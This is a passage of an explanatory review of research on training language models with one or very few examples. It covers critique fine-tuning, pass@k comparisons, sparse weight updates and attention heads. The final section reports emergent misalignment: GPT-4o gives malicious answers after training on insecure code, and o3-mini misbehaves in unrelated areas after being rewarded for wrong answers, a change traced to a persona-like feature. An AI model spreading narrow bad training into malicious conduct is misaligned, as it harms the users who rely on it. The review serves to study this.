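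The model also picked up different habits from different problems. It used words such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" most often after training on a number theory problem, and wrote the most code after training on an intermediate algebra problem. It used code mainly to produce answers in mathematics and to check them in physics and chemistry. *One Sample to Rule Them All* found no direct connection between these checking habits and better reasoning. The increase in rechecking words that Wang and colleagues observed is therefore good evidence that the model's style changed, but not that its ability improved.

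### Learning to criticize solutions to one problem

Supervised fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, can produce broad gains from one problem. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) had ten open models write 100 solutions to the wind problem, some right and some wrong. Seven stronger commercial models then wrote a critique of each solution. The team kept 600 critiques after filtering and fine-tuned a model to write the critique when given the problem and the solution.

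For comparison, they trained models to imitate 600 correct solutions to the same problem. The table gives averages over six math benchmarks. The scores for the two Qwen2.5-Math models before training are the higher ones that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

| Model | Untrained | Imitating solutions | One-example RLVR | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.0% | 18.5% | 33.8% | 32.8% |
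| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 22.9% | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 15.4% | 19.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1% | 24.6% | Not tested | 36.0% |

Training all four models to imitate correct solutions to one problem made them worse, while training them to critique solutions improved them about as much as RLVR did, with roughly a twentieth of the computation. The gain can't be a memorized response, because the models practiced judging solutions but were tested on solving problems.

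The training data still contained far more information than a single answer key. The critiques, at about 614 tokens each, total about 370,000 tokens of text from stronger models, which could have taught the trained models something new. The critiques also gave them practice at finishing a calculation and stating a conclusion, so this experiment does not show whether the models learned a new skill or improved a habit either.

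The example critique printed in the paper is wrong. It approves a solution that gives the cube root of 2048 as 12, then checks the answer by miscalculating 1728 × 4/256 as 32 instead of 27. The filter was supposed to remove such errors. One bad critique among 600 may do no harm, but this is another case in which training on the wind problem worked despite a faulty label.

Wang, Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three kinds of question from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. The three kinds cover causes, ambiguous pronouns, and dates and times.

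| Source of the one training problem | Causes | Ambiguous pronouns | Dates and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Causes | 41.5% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 34.5% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| Dates and times | 37.0% | 28.3% | 14.0% |

The results show both a general effect and a specific one. On ambiguous pronouns, training on any of the three problems raised the score by about 20 points, and the pronoun problem helped least, as we would expect from a general change. On dates and times, the problem on that topic gave by far the best score, and the pronoun problem gave no gain. The specific effect is small in absolute terms, since 5 points on that test is 10 questions out of 200.

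### Success over many attempts

If training adds a skill, the model should solve problems that it could not solve before, however many times it tried. Pass@k, the measure of success in at least one of k attempts, tests this. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Training can raise a model's average accuracy on one attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.05%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 26% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving the second.

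In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, using the same prompts for both. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them on every math benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts.

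Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems with an accuracy below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. The trained model had also solved 25 such problems, and 23 of them had at least one sound solution. They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could add new ones.

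These models had trained on thousands of correctly graded problems. If that training adds little new ability, it would be surprising if one problem added more, especially one the model could already nearly solve. Wang and colleagues cited the result as support for their view that the base model already has the ability. The argument is indirect because it applies a conclusion about larger training sets to one-example training. Memorization also complicates the argument for Qwen, since a base model that saw a problem in pretraining may recall the solution in one attempt out of many.

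Several papers from 2026 disagree about how general the finding is. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling pass@256 score hides gains. It tracked individual problems during ordinary RLVR and found that some became solvable, while a growing number of others became unsolvable as training went on. The paper attributes the losses to overtraining on problems the model already solves. When it restricted updates to problems on which none of eight rollouts had been correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on two difficult benchmarks. Updates on easier problems could lower pass@256.

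*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that the standard method has trouble going beyond the base model, because a problem with no correct rollout provides nothing to reinforce. To get around this, it proposes changing the order and difficulty of the problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is more skeptical and argues that, without an outside source of solutions, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already samples.

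The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces new abilities by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. The chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 90%, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts, so it regularly solves a problem that it almost never solved before.

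By that account, a disposition can turn into a skill. A habit of finishing each calculation carefully applies to many kinds of problems and has the largest effect on long ones. This could help explain why training on the wind problem improved AIME scores more than a format reward did, although neither study tested the connection. The evidence for new ability is stronger for ordinary RLVR with many examples. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, it taught Qwen to solve logic puzzles that the model had almost always failed.

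### How much of the model changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

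The changed parameters were spread across nearly every weight matrix in every layer, and together they could affect almost any direction in which the matrix acts. When the team repeated a training run but allowed only those parameters to change, the resulting model was nearly identical to the one from the original run and did at least as well on the tests. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the parameters that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Runs with different training data also overlapped more than expected by chance.

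Rounding may explain part of this sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a parameter as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and the models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so if a weight changes by less than half that amount, the change is rounded away. Reinforcement learning uses small steps, so many tiny changes could be lost.

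A small change to the weights is consistent with the idea that training uses abilities the model already has. It does not show whether training changed the response to one prompt or a general disposition, because every prompt passes through the same weights, and changing 5% of them can affect every answer or almost none. The overlap between the weights changed in runs with different data is more informative, because it suggests that training on different problems affects some of the same parts of the model.

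Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which attention heads affected Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's output on competition problems at different points in training. Supervised training brought many new heads into use, and most stayed in use. GRPO brought in only a few at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The team concluded that GRPO mostly adjusts existing pathways and does not build new ones.

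They then took the heads that GRPO had brought into use early in one run and changed their strength in the untrained model. Strengthening them by 30% raised the model's MATH score from 56% to 60%, and halving their strength raised it to 63%. AIME 2024 scores fell both times, and halving the heads' strength lowered the score from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four questions to one. Since the MATH score rose whether the heads were strengthened or weakened, the gains can't mean that these heads hold a mathematical skill. As with the entropy experiments, a simpler explanation is that many kinds of disturbance can remove the untrained model's faults.

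### When rewards for wrong answers spread

Training on a narrow set of prompts can also make a model worse on unrelated ones. Researchers had already found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after supervised training on insecure code. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in narrow fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in one field also made it behave badly in others. The researchers traced the change to a few features in the model's internal activity that resemble personas. The most important one was active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening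 it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehavior. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behavior.

Rewarding wrong medical advice produced a worse model, a clear case of a disposition spreading far beyond the training prompts. The Qwen results look odd by comparison, because rewarding wrong math answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 24 points. The explanation below is inferred from separate experiments with different models, tasks and tests.

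The rewarded answers were wrong in different ways. Under the drift formula, whatever distinguishes rewarded responses from unrewarded ones spreads to other prompts. A grader that rewards bad advice favors what the bad answers have in common, such as carelessness or an intention to mislead. The incorrect labels in the *Spurious Rewards* study were Qwen's most common answers, so to match one, the model had to make an honest attempt and finish it. Rewarding these labels may therefore have mostly favored complete and orderly solutions.

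If so, a math reward that consistently favors wrong answers should do harm. This fits two earlier results, the collapse the Fudan team saw when it rewarded every wrong answer and the low scores Wang and colleagues got when they used 4 as the answer to the wind problem.

The models also differed in how much they could improve. Almost any training could repair some of the Qwen base model's faults, and that improvement could hide some damage. OpenAI had already trained o3-mini extensively to follow instructions and reason, so it had few such faults left. Whether it got better or worse was therefore more likely to depend on what was rewarded.

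Finally, OpenAI's team looked for bad conduct on unrelated questions, while Shao and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics. A model can improve at mathematics while its conduct elsewhere gets better or worse. Testing Shao and colleagues' models on the OpenAI team's questions would show whether rewarding wrong math answers had changed anything besides how Qwen does mathematics.
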